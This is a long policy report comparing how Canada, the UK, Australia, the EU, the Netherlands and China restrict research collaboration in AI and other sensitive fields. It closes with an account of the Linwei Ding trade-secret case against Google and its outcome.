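| Canada's grant policy | A federal grant application | Funding agencies | Sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher has ties to a listed institution | No grant |
| UK postgraduate and researcher vetting | A foreigner's plan to study or do research in a sensitive subject | Foreign Office | Subjects with military uses, including AI; many allied nationalities are exempt | No visa for that work |
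| UK investment law | The purchase of a company or asset, including intellectual property | A government minister | Buyers of any nationality | A blocked deal, or conditions on it |
| Australian defense trade controls | Giving controlled technology to a foreign person | Defence Department | Listed military and dual-use technology; the US and UK are mostly exempt | No permit, so going ahead is a crime |
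| Horizon Europe, the EU research program | A bid that includes a Chinese or Chinese-controlled organization | European Commission | AI and other strategic fields | The organization cannot take part |
| Dutch screening bill (not enacted) | A request for access to sensitive technology | A screening agency | Researchers and master's students of any nationality | No access |

### Canada's two lists

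Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect on May 1, 2024. It applies to the three federal research councils and to the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research facilities. The policy uses two lists. The first, the Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research Areas* (2024), covers 11 broad fields, including AI, quantum science and robotics. According to the University of Waterloo, the second included 103 research organizations in China, Iran and Russia in 2024 because of their direct or indirect connections to military, defense or state security bodies.

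According to the University of Guelph's *U of G Guide to the Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations*, a project fails only if the research aims to advance a listed technology and at least one researcher supported by the grant is affiliated with a listed organization or receives money or in-kind support from one.

For example, a computer scientist in Toronto might apply for a grant to develop a better way for robots to recognize objects. If one of her postdocs holds even a harmless, unpaid post at Beihang University, which is on the list, the agency will refuse the grant. The postdoc could avoid this by resigning from Beihang before the team applies. The post would not matter if the group only wanted to count salmon with an existing vision model, because the project would use AI without advancing it. A paper written with a Beihang scientist three years ago would not matter either,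 because it is neither a current affiliation nor support.

Researchers sign a statement that they have no such ties, based on the lists in force when they apply. According to the University of Toronto's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC) Policy*, the requirement applies to everyone on the grant for as long as they work on it, including team members who did not have to sign. A student who joins the robot project in its second year therefore cannot accept a Beihang scholarship.

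This test is clearer than the Pentagon's matrix, which takes co-authors into account, and narrower than NSF's planned ban, which applies in every field. It also misses more risks, and the Government of Canada acknowledges that partners on neither list may be risky and encourages universities to check them too. Separate guidelines on research partnerships use the same list of fields.

The number of refused grants would be a poor measure of the policy's effects, because researchers know the test in advance and can give up a foreign post or decide not to apply. A grant rule also cannot prevent theft by hackers. In July 2026, Radio-Canada reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had targeted Canadian university research (cited in Dabboor, 2026, *Newsline Research Security*).

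### Vetting, advice and investment law in the UK

The UK's main check on individuals is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to study or research subjects that might contribute to weapons or other advanced military technology. Applicants describe their planned research, and officials decide whether it is too risky. Citizens of the United States, EU countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and a few other countries are exempt.

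The Foreign Office refused 1,104 applicants in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016, according to figures the Guardian published in March 2023. Part of the increase probably occurred because the government added advanced conventional weapons technology to the scheme in late 2020 and extended it from students to researchers in 2021. The figures do not include the number of applications, which is needed to calculate a refusal rate.

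The UK government's role in research collaborations is mostly advisory. Its Research Collaboration Advice Team began work with universities in March 2022 and has 19 staff. By March 2026 it had dealt with more than 155 institutions and managed over 500 cases, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). AI was among the most common topics, and universities raised most of the detailed cases. The team can suggest safeguards, but the university decides. Universities face some pressure from UKRI, the main public research funder, which since 2021 has required grant holders to carry out due diligence on their collaborations.

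The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block deals by British as well as foreign buyers. It covers purchases of assets as well as companies, so it can apply when a university licenses an invention. The government first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The act has less effect on ordinary joint research, which involves no purchase.

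A more recent law, the National Security Act 2023, puts individual academics at risk of prosecution. It makes it a crime to materially assist a foreign intelligence service if the person ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so. On September 30, 2026, MI5, the domestic security service, publicly linked the China General Technology Research Institution to China's Ministry of State Security. MI5 had identified more than 100 academics who contributed to projects the institution funded, in fields that included AI, cybersecurity and covert communications. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that after such a warning, anyone working with the institution ought to know about the link.

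Academics may still not know that they are taking the institution's money, because it sometimes uses another name and may be the ultimate source of funds that reach a British laboratory through a Chinese university. The UK has no national database of international research collaborations, according to Wonkhe. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked university heads to make sure their staff ended all arrangements with the institution.

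### The British strategy and the "chilling effect"

In November 2025 a UK minister promised a Research Security Strategy that would bring together the government's view of the subject for the first time, according to Narayan (2025), in *Research*. The think tank RUSI expected the strategy to enlarge the advice team. It was still unpublished on September 25, 2026, and does not appear to have come out since. The government issued guidance on foreign interference in February 2026. It has announced a £3 million package that includes a way for university leaders to report concerns directly to the government and the security services.

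A University of Manchester report in September found that tighter security measures could have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026). The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes the researchers' plan to use publication records to find British academics with foreign collaborators, survey them on a large scale and interview some in depth. This is a good way to learn how academics respond to the rules, but it is less useful for measuring lost research because it relies on academics' own accounts of their choices and may miss those who never began working with anyone abroad.

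In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described a related problem. The British system "lacks agility and speed," so cautious universities give up potentially valuable collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). The committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) recommended more resources for research security. If slow advice is the cause, a larger advice team could reduce the chilling effect and catch more risky projects. It would help less with academics who avoid Chinese partners because they fear prosecution.

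### Australia's guidelines and defense trade controls

Australia began with voluntary guidelines. A taskforce of university leaders and government officials published them in 2019, after concern about Chinese influence on campuses, and revised them in 2021. The guidelines don't name any country. Under them, universities should make senior staff responsible for managing the risk of foreign interference, ask researchers about foreign ties, and vet partners more closely when the work is more sensitive. Each university decides how to respond to any problems it finds.

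Since 2020, Australian public universities have had to notify the foreign minister of agreements with foreign governments and with foreign universities that lack autonomy from their governments. The minister can cancel an agreement that conflicts with Australia's foreign policy. Since 2024, the government has also been able to refuse a visa if it sees an unreasonable risk that the applicant would pass on critical technology.

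Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 is much stricter. Australia already controlled exports of items on its Defence and Strategic Goods List, which covers military and dual-use technology. The act made it an offense to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, much like the American deemed-export rule. It also covers some transfers abroad of technology that came from Australia. The new offenses have applied since March 2025 and carry a maximum penalty of ten years in prison.

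Most transfers of controlled technology from Australia to the United States and the UK need no permit. The three countries wanted to share military technology more easily under AUKUS, their defense pact, and the United States would relax its own controls only if Australia's were comparable. Australia also exempted people from about two dozen other friendly countries from the rule on transfers inside Australia. A Melbourne laboratory can therefore show a British engineer controlled designs for an autonomous submarine without a permit, but it needs one to show them to a Chinese colleague.

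Universities objected that the bill could criminalize ordinary research, and Parliament added an exception for fundamental research. As in the United States, the exception protects much academic AI research. The act matters more for defense-funded projects and work with companies. The new offenses are too recent for publication data to show much about their effects.

### The EU's recommendation and Horizon Europe

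National governments in the EU control most of their own research funding and security policy, so the EU has less power than Canada or Australia to impose a single system. In May 2024 the 27 member states unanimously adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. Under it, universities should consider their own vulnerabilities, the research field, the foreign partner and the partner's country together. Universities keep primary responsibility for security, and governments are supposed to give them guidance and information about threats.

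The recommendation is "country-agnostic," meaning the same method applies to partners everywhere. The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026) argues that rules aimed at one country can lead to discrimination and cause officials to overlook threats from others. But it also considers countries with authoritarian governments and little academic freedom to be high risk, so a Chinese partner would usually attract more attention than a Canadian one.

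The Commission found that the maturity of research security policies varied greatly between and within member states. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Ireland's first 'research security' guidelines issued to third-level institutions* that Ireland issued its first guidelines only in September 2026. The Commission was preparing a European center of expertise and a platform to help universities check partners.

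The EU is less neutral toward China when it funds research itself. Its research program, Horizon Europe, has a budget of roughly €93 billion over seven years. For 2026 and 2027, organizations based in China or under Chinese control cannot take part in innovation actions, which are projects close to the market. They are also excluded from research projects in several strategic fields, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, according to Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026–2027 Work Programme*. The exclusions also cover Chinese-owned laboratories in Europe.

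A draft of these rules went further and barred universities linked to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which runs the Seven Sons, from the entire program because Horizon research must have exclusively civil applications, according to Briefly's *Brussels weighs banning China from major EU research scheme*. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor program for 2028 to 2034 that could support dual-use research, so this reason may no longer apply if the member states and the European Parliament approve the proposal. The EU would have a stronger motive to exclude such universities from projects with military uses, but it would have to justify the exclusion by the risk the universities pose.

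These limits do not stop a professor in Munich from writing a paper with a colleague in Beijing using German money.

### The Dutch attempt to screen researchers

The Netherlands tried to check individuals as well as projects. It announced a screening plan in 2022 and published a draft law in April 2025. Universities and research institutes would have identified where they worked with sensitive technology, in fields such as AI, quantum technology and microchips. Researchers and master's students would then have needed clearance before working with it. Pascoe (2026) reports in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* that the plan would have required about 8,000 checks a year.

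In June 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament that screening on this scale was not feasible. Her letter, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), is unusually frank about the reasons:

- The draft did not define precisely enough where screening was necessary. Institutions might have screened far more people than the risk justified, which would have caused delays and driven away students and researchers.
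- Institutions would have had to publish their decisions about which units were sensitive, giving foreign intelligence services a guide to where to look.
- Officials needed people who understood both the latest technology and national security. Such people were scarce and scattered across different organizations.
- Companies were outside the plan, so an unscreened employee could have had the same access as a screened academic in a joint project.

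The governing parties had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. This would have reduced the number of checks, but the government had already concluded that singling out people from outside the EU would not survive a legal challenge. The Netherlands does apply country-specific rules where EU sanctions require them. Since 2019 a government taskforce has helped universities avoid transferring certain knowledge to sanctioned countries, which now include Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus but not China.

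Letschert is now studying a narrower version with a shorter list of technologies, which may leave out master's students. She is considering whether to make institutions control access themselves. She hopes to report on feasibility in spring 2027, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). The Dutch academy of sciences and the main research funder welcomed the narrower approach but still saw risks of discrimination and harm to academic freedom.

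Screening also depends on whether applicants tell the truth about themselves. In November 2026 the Dutch government sent parliament a RAND study of identity and document fraud that compared screening in the Netherlands, Australia, Germany and Sweden. An earlier study for the government found that Dutch institutions check identity documents at several stages but check CVs and references less.

### Neutral rules and named institutions

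Strict neutrality on nationality can be hard to put into practice, as the Dutch plan shows. If officials cannot exclude people by nationality, they must either screen everyone or define the dangerous technology very precisely, and the Netherlands did not have enough experts to define it. Britain keeps ATAS manageable by exempting allied nationalities, but as a result it checks a Chinese applicant with no military ties and exempts an American with a paid post at a Chinese defense university.

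Canada's method catches the American researcher because it checks affiliation rather than nationality. It also needs few experts, since a funding agency only has to check two lists. But like the American bans, it depends on an up-to-date list and can miss a defense group at an unlisted university. The fiscal year 2025 edition of the US Defense Department's list named 130 institutions, according to *The Department of War Releases Updated List of Foreign Institutions*.

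Canada's approach is probably the better basis for deciding on grants, if someone also reviews risky partners who are not listed. Advice services like Britain's can do this without a formal ban. Individual vetting is harder to justify for a field as broad as AI, though it makes sense for a few laboratories where a newcomer would learn things that nobody intends to publish.

The available figures do not show which approach protects more. Britain refused 1,104 people and Canada listed 103 organizations, but neither figure measures how much knowledge stayed out of Chinese hands. A researcher refused by one country may also go to another, as many Chinese students who avoided the United States did. Letschert warned that Dutch knowledge could leak through partner institutions in neighboring countries with weaker rules.

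## China's own restrictions on researchers, data and exchange

Western governments wrote most of their research security rules with China in mind, but China also tries to keep knowledge from its rivals. Since 2020 it has put some AI technologies under export control, required clearance before certain data leave the country and widened its legal definition of espionage. It has also begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI researchers at private companies, according to press reports.

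### Export controls on algorithms

Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Exporting a restricted technology requires a license, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* describes five AI technologies that the government added to the restricted list in August 2020: speech synthesis, voice recognition, automated grading of exam answers, AI user interfaces and personalized recommendations. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The entry on recommendations covers the kind of algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users, so it gave Beijing a say in any sale.

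The government later relaxed some of these controls. In December 2023 it cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). While that revision was still a draft, Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* noted that it would lift the restriction on foreign-language AI interfaces. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a Georgetown University translation of the July 2025 version, shows that the entries on speech, interfaces and exam grading now cover only technology specialized for Chinese and China's minority languages. None of the AI entries mentions large language models or methods for training them.

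Other entries could still affect AI research. One restricts software that lets drones navigate and avoid obstacles on their own. Suppose the American professor with the drone project asked colleagues at the Chinese university where she holds a visiting title to write some of the flight software. They might need a Chinese export license to send it to her, even if the American funding agency had approved the partnership.

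### Sending research data abroad

The Data Security Law, which took effect on September 1, 2021, defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form," according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a Stanford translation. This definition covers training sets, laboratory notes and survey answers. Ministries and regional governments draw up catalogues of "important data," whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the public interest, or the rights of people and organizations. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the official English text, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for institutions that illegally send important data abroad, and up to 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible.

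Unlike the American export regulations, the law has no general exclusion for research that scientists intend to publish. It also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without government approval. An American prosecutor who suspected a professor of hiding a second laboratory in China could therefore have trouble getting the laboratory's records.

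In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates data, eased the rules on sending data abroad. Hao (2024) translates the new rules in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. The requirements for an ordinary university depend on the kind of data and, for personal information, on how many people's data it has sent abroad since January 1 of the current year.

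| Data sent abroad | What the university needs |
|---|---|
| Data from academic cooperation, with no personal information or important data | No clearance |
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No clearance |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
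| Personal information above those limits, or any important data | A government security assessment |

For example, a Beijing hospital that wanted to send identifiable scans of 4,000 patients to a Boston team training a diagnostic model would need the patients' consent and either a standard contract or certification. With 10,000 patients, it would need a security assessment. Separate rules on health and genetic data add to the paperwork. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control* concludes that China's system allows selected international projects but makes it hard to pool data globally, which medical AI often requires.

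The 2024 rules also exempt a university from seeking an assessment for important data unless an authority has told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important. Some foreign funders were still worried a year later, although this exemption should have reduced the uncertainty. The German Research Foundation, the Swedish Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation told Reuters that they had offered no new joint funding with the National Natural Science Foundation of China since 2021. The Swiss funder said the meaning of "important data" was unclear, so researchers could not easily tell when a project might lead to penalties, according to The Standard's *China's data protection rules prompt pause from major European research funders*. A European official said China's science ministry had suggested that researchers sort out such problems themselves.

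The German foundation has since resumed joint funding on a small scale. In July 2025 it opened its first joint call with the Chinese foundation in four years, limited to an area of mathematics where it expected no sensitive data or military uses, according to DFG's *25 Years of the Sino-German Center in Beijing* (2025). A joint call in 2017 had drawn more than 550 proposals. The German foundation blames the interruption on the pandemic as well as the data law.

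American agencies raised similar concerns before the US–China science agreement was renewed in December 2024. The Standard reported that the agreement now commits the two governments to exchange data from their joint activities fully and promptly. That helps government projects, but a professor's private arrangement with a colleague in Shanghai still depends on Chinese rules.

### Access to academic databases

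From April 1, 2023, foreign universities could no longer download theses, conference proceedings, patents or statistics from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) from the Council on East Asian Libraries. CNKI is a commercial database estimated to hold more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China. The suspension was not uniform outside mainland China, as Hong Kong Baptist University kept its access to theses.

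CNKI told that university it had to comply with rules on sending data abroad, according to HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023). The regulator had been investigating the company since June 2022 because its database held sensitive information about major projects and core technologies, according to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. Some foreign scholars also lost access to other Chinese databases.

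Much of this access has returned. By April 2024, foreign subscribers could again download theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, a notice from CNKI's distributor, East View.

The suspension probably hid few advances in AI, because Chinese researchers present much of their best work in English at international conferences. It was a greater problem for people who study China, including analysts who use Chinese-language sources to find out which university laboratories work for the military. If these analysts lose those sources, foreign universities will find it harder to tell risky partners from harmless ones.

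### The counter-espionage law

The 2023 revision of China's counter-espionage law extended the protection of state secrets and intelligence to other material. Under the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage now includes stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests." Ordinary scientific exchange does not meet this definition, because the conduct has to be illicit. But the definition does not specify what counts as a national interest, and a document no longer needs a secrecy marking or any official status to be covered.

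State security officers can inspect people's electronic devices and obtain relevant documents with the approval of a city-level superior. A visiting American scientist might therefore have to open a laptop that contains colleagues' unpublished work. The law also lets officials stop anyone suspected of espionage, including a foreigner, from leaving China. They can also stop a Chinese citizen who is not suspected of anything if they think the person might harm national security or cause major losses to national interests after leaving.

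In October 2023 the Ministry of State Security rejected foreign criticism of the law, saying it was aimed at a very small number of illegal acts, according to Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations* (2023). That may be true of how officers use the law, but a foreign scientist planning a visit can rely only on the text and the ministry's assurance.

### Travel controls on AI staff

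China has long restricted foreign travel by officials and by employees of state companies. In March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers at private companies not to visit the United States, though this was advice rather than a ban. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to a summit in Paris in February 2025. His refusal does not show that officials told him to stay at home.

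Later that month *The Information*, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key staff, especially in research and development. These staff needed approval to travel abroad, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*. The report relied on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether the state or the company imposed the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The company might have imposed them itself to stop rivals from hiring its researchers.

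The state was more directly involved in the case of Manus, which makes AI agents. The company moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta bought it that December for a reported $2 billion. Chinese officials then began reviewing the sale. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them not to leave China during the review, according to the *Financial Times*. Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* cites three unnamed people on the summons and two of them on the travel ban.

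The commission then publicly prohibited the acquisition on April 27 and ordered the companies to undo it. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reported that by then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money. The companies separated anyway. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the user data from its months under Meta, according to *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that in September Manus was again operating under its original founders. The China Daily article does not mention the travel bans or whether officials have lifted them.

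In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader requirement that senior researchers, founders and executives at leading private AI companies get official permission before any trip abroad, according to a summary by the website Noqta (2026). If this is accurate, China now treats them much like staff at state companies or in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. Press reports are the only public source on all these travel controls, so it is hard to say how many people need permission or how often officials refuse it.

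### Beijing's reasons and the costs to researchers

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials feared travelers might reveal confidential information, American companies might acquire Chinese technology, and foreign authorities might detain Chinese executives to put pressure on Beijing. The last fear has a precedent. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer in 2018 at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years.

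The Manus case illustrates Beijing's fear of losing technology. Kam (2026) argues in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* that Beijing saw the sale as a transfer of Chinese AI skills to an American competitor, regardless of the company's legal address. On this view, the founders and engineers were part of what Meta was buying. The ban on the founders' travel is consistent with Kam's interpretation. An export license can cover source code, but it would not stop an engineer from rebuilding a similar system at Meta.

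Travel controls can keep that tacit knowledge in China, but they also stop Chinese researchers from acquiring more of it abroad. A researcher who misses a conference can read the papers, but can't ask the authors which experiments failed. Nobody appears to have measured this loss. The closest evidence is a study by Aghion and colleagues of Chinese scientists with American co-authors, but it examined American restrictions.

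The controls may also weaken researchers' bargaining position at home, since an employer has less reason to match a foreign offer if the employee cannot easily leave, and they could discourage the people China most wants to attract. A Chinese scientist at an American university may hesitate to return if a senior job in Beijing means asking permission for every trip abroad. Company founders have a similar problem, and Gordon suggests that some may start their companies overseas from the start, in which case China would lose them earlier than it does now.

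### Exchange that China still encourages

China officially maintains that security controls and scientific exchange are compatible. When the commerce ministry revised the export catalogue in 2025, it said that China remained committed to opening up and was ready to deepen technological exchanges, CGTN reported. The Data Security Law also commits China to promoting the "secure and free flow of data" across borders, but another article allows it to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data and related technology.

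The government has made it easier for some foreign scientists to enter China. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer from a Chinese employer. It also offers scholarships to foreign students, and in 2023 Xi Jinping promised to invite 50,000 young Americans to China for study and exchanges over five years. Foreign researchers also speak at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In 2026 China has been trying to rebuild scientific ties with Europe, where some people in research policy are wary of these efforts, according to Science Business.

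Chinese AI researchers still publish widely, and several of the country's leading companies release their model weights. Even the state-backed association that stopped paying for travel to NeurIPS in March 2026 was protesting against the exclusion of Chinese institutions. But the state has more control over what foreigners learn from publications and visits to China than over what they learn from Chinese experts who travel abroad. A company can decide what to put in a paper, and a host can decide which laboratories to show a visitor, but neither can supervise a senior engineer's private conversations overseas.

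## Espionage and trade-secret cases in AI

Beijing restricts its AI engineers' travel partly because it fears what they might take to American companies. Washington likewise fears what engineers might take from American companies to China. Its most prominent AI case so far is against Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen Google's trade secrets to benefit the Chinese government. Seven months later the judge let the theft convictions stand but acquitted him of economic espionage.

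### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential documents for about a year, starting in May 2022. He avoided immediate detection partly by pasting their contents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account.

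The documents described the AI chips Google designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the machines that hold them. They also covered Google's systems for graphics processors bought from another company, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment was a trained model. A rival with these files would still have had to obtain or manufacture the chips, but could have skipped a lot of design work.

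Accounts differ on how much material the former Google engineer uploaded. Prosecutors put it at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives more than 2,000 pages. The larger figure probably covers everything he uploaded, and the smaller one only the material containing the trade secrets at issue.

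A few weeks after the first uploads, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that described the team's experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

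### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's information, but he did not mention the 1,000 or more files in his first account. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

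Google then learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its investigators locked his laptop, reviewed his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security video also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

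Google already had many of the defenses that a security adviser would recommend. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff whose work involved them, restricted network access from China, and compared login locations with badge records. Ding got around much of this with a notes application and a colleague's help. Google's most serious mistake was not searching his full transfer history on December 8, when it already had reason to suspect him. The U.S. Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he made that copy after signing the statement. A full search on December 8 might have let investigators secure the account first.

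Other companies can take some fairly inexpensive precautions. After one suspicious transfer, a company should check everything the employee has copied and verify any deletions itself. It should also monitor copying into other applications as well as the movement of whole files. Narrower access might have helped too, because Ding's duties included software for graphics processors, yet he could open detailed designs for TPUs. However, engineers who cannot read each other's designs will find it harder to make the parts work together.

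### The two offenses

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, they replaced these with 14 counts, charging him with both theft and economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets.

| What prosecutors must prove | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage | Evidence against Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant knowingly took, copied or kept the material without permission | Yes | Yes | Uploads to his personal account |
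| The material was a trade secret | Yes | Yes | Unpublished designs that Google restricted |
| It related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Yes | No | Google's data centers and cloud business |
| The defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit | Yes | No | His work for Rongshu and plans for Zhisuan |
| The defendant knew or intended that the owner would suffer harm | Yes | No | His plan to copy Google's platform |
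| The defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one | No | Yes | Plans from late 2023, after the uploads |

Theft carries up to ten years in prison per count, and economic espionage up to 15.

Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage counts because no government had sponsored him and he had never handed over the secrets. Chhabria refused in June 2025, ruling that the statute requires neither, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). In a case against an engineer who had sought Chinese state funding for his businesses, a federal appeals court had also found that a foreign government need not coordinate the theft, according to Midpage's summary, *United States v. Zheng*.

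But Chhabria distinguished a benefit to the Chinese government from one to China as a country or to Ding himself. He doubted that Ding's enthusiasm for national AI policy proved much. The better evidence was a company memo about selling Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments, which was enough for the charges to go to trial.

At the trial, prosecutors also showed that Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China match international computing power. His lawyers replied that there was no evidence he intended to use the documents for his startup or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation.

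Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). That finding was enough for the theft counts, since the intended beneficiary can be anyone except the owner.

On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, mainly because of timing. The charged thefts ended in April 2023, while the evidence about government customers came from September to December. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with state bodies all along and that his December download continued the same crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a separate theft. He also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the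 government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The acquittal is therefore narrower than it may look. Chhabria had already accepted that intending to serve state customers could satisfy the statute. If prosecutors had clearly built the case around the December download, the plans would have dated from the same months as the crime, and the counts might have survived. The ruling does make it harder to argue that any theft for a Chinese AI startup is intended to help the Chinese state, just because the state wants a strong AI industry.

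The judge was also uneasy about the government's reasons for the espionage charges. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He nevertheless rejected Ding's later claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

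### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The prison term was far below the ten-year maximum for each theft count. Chhabria had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

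On October 19, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had invested in Ding's startup, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). For at least one of the funds, the sanctions freeze any property under US jurisdiction and forbid almost all transactions except importing goods, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a reprint of the official listing.

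The law behind these sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, covers foreign people and organizations involved in significant thefts of trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February 2026 against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Because the law does not require a link to a foreign government, the department could act against Ding's investors two months after prosecutors failed to prove such a link. It also did not have to prove in court what the investors knew.

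Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government may also appeal the acquittal, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the standard for winning as demanding.

### Other thefts from AI and chip companies

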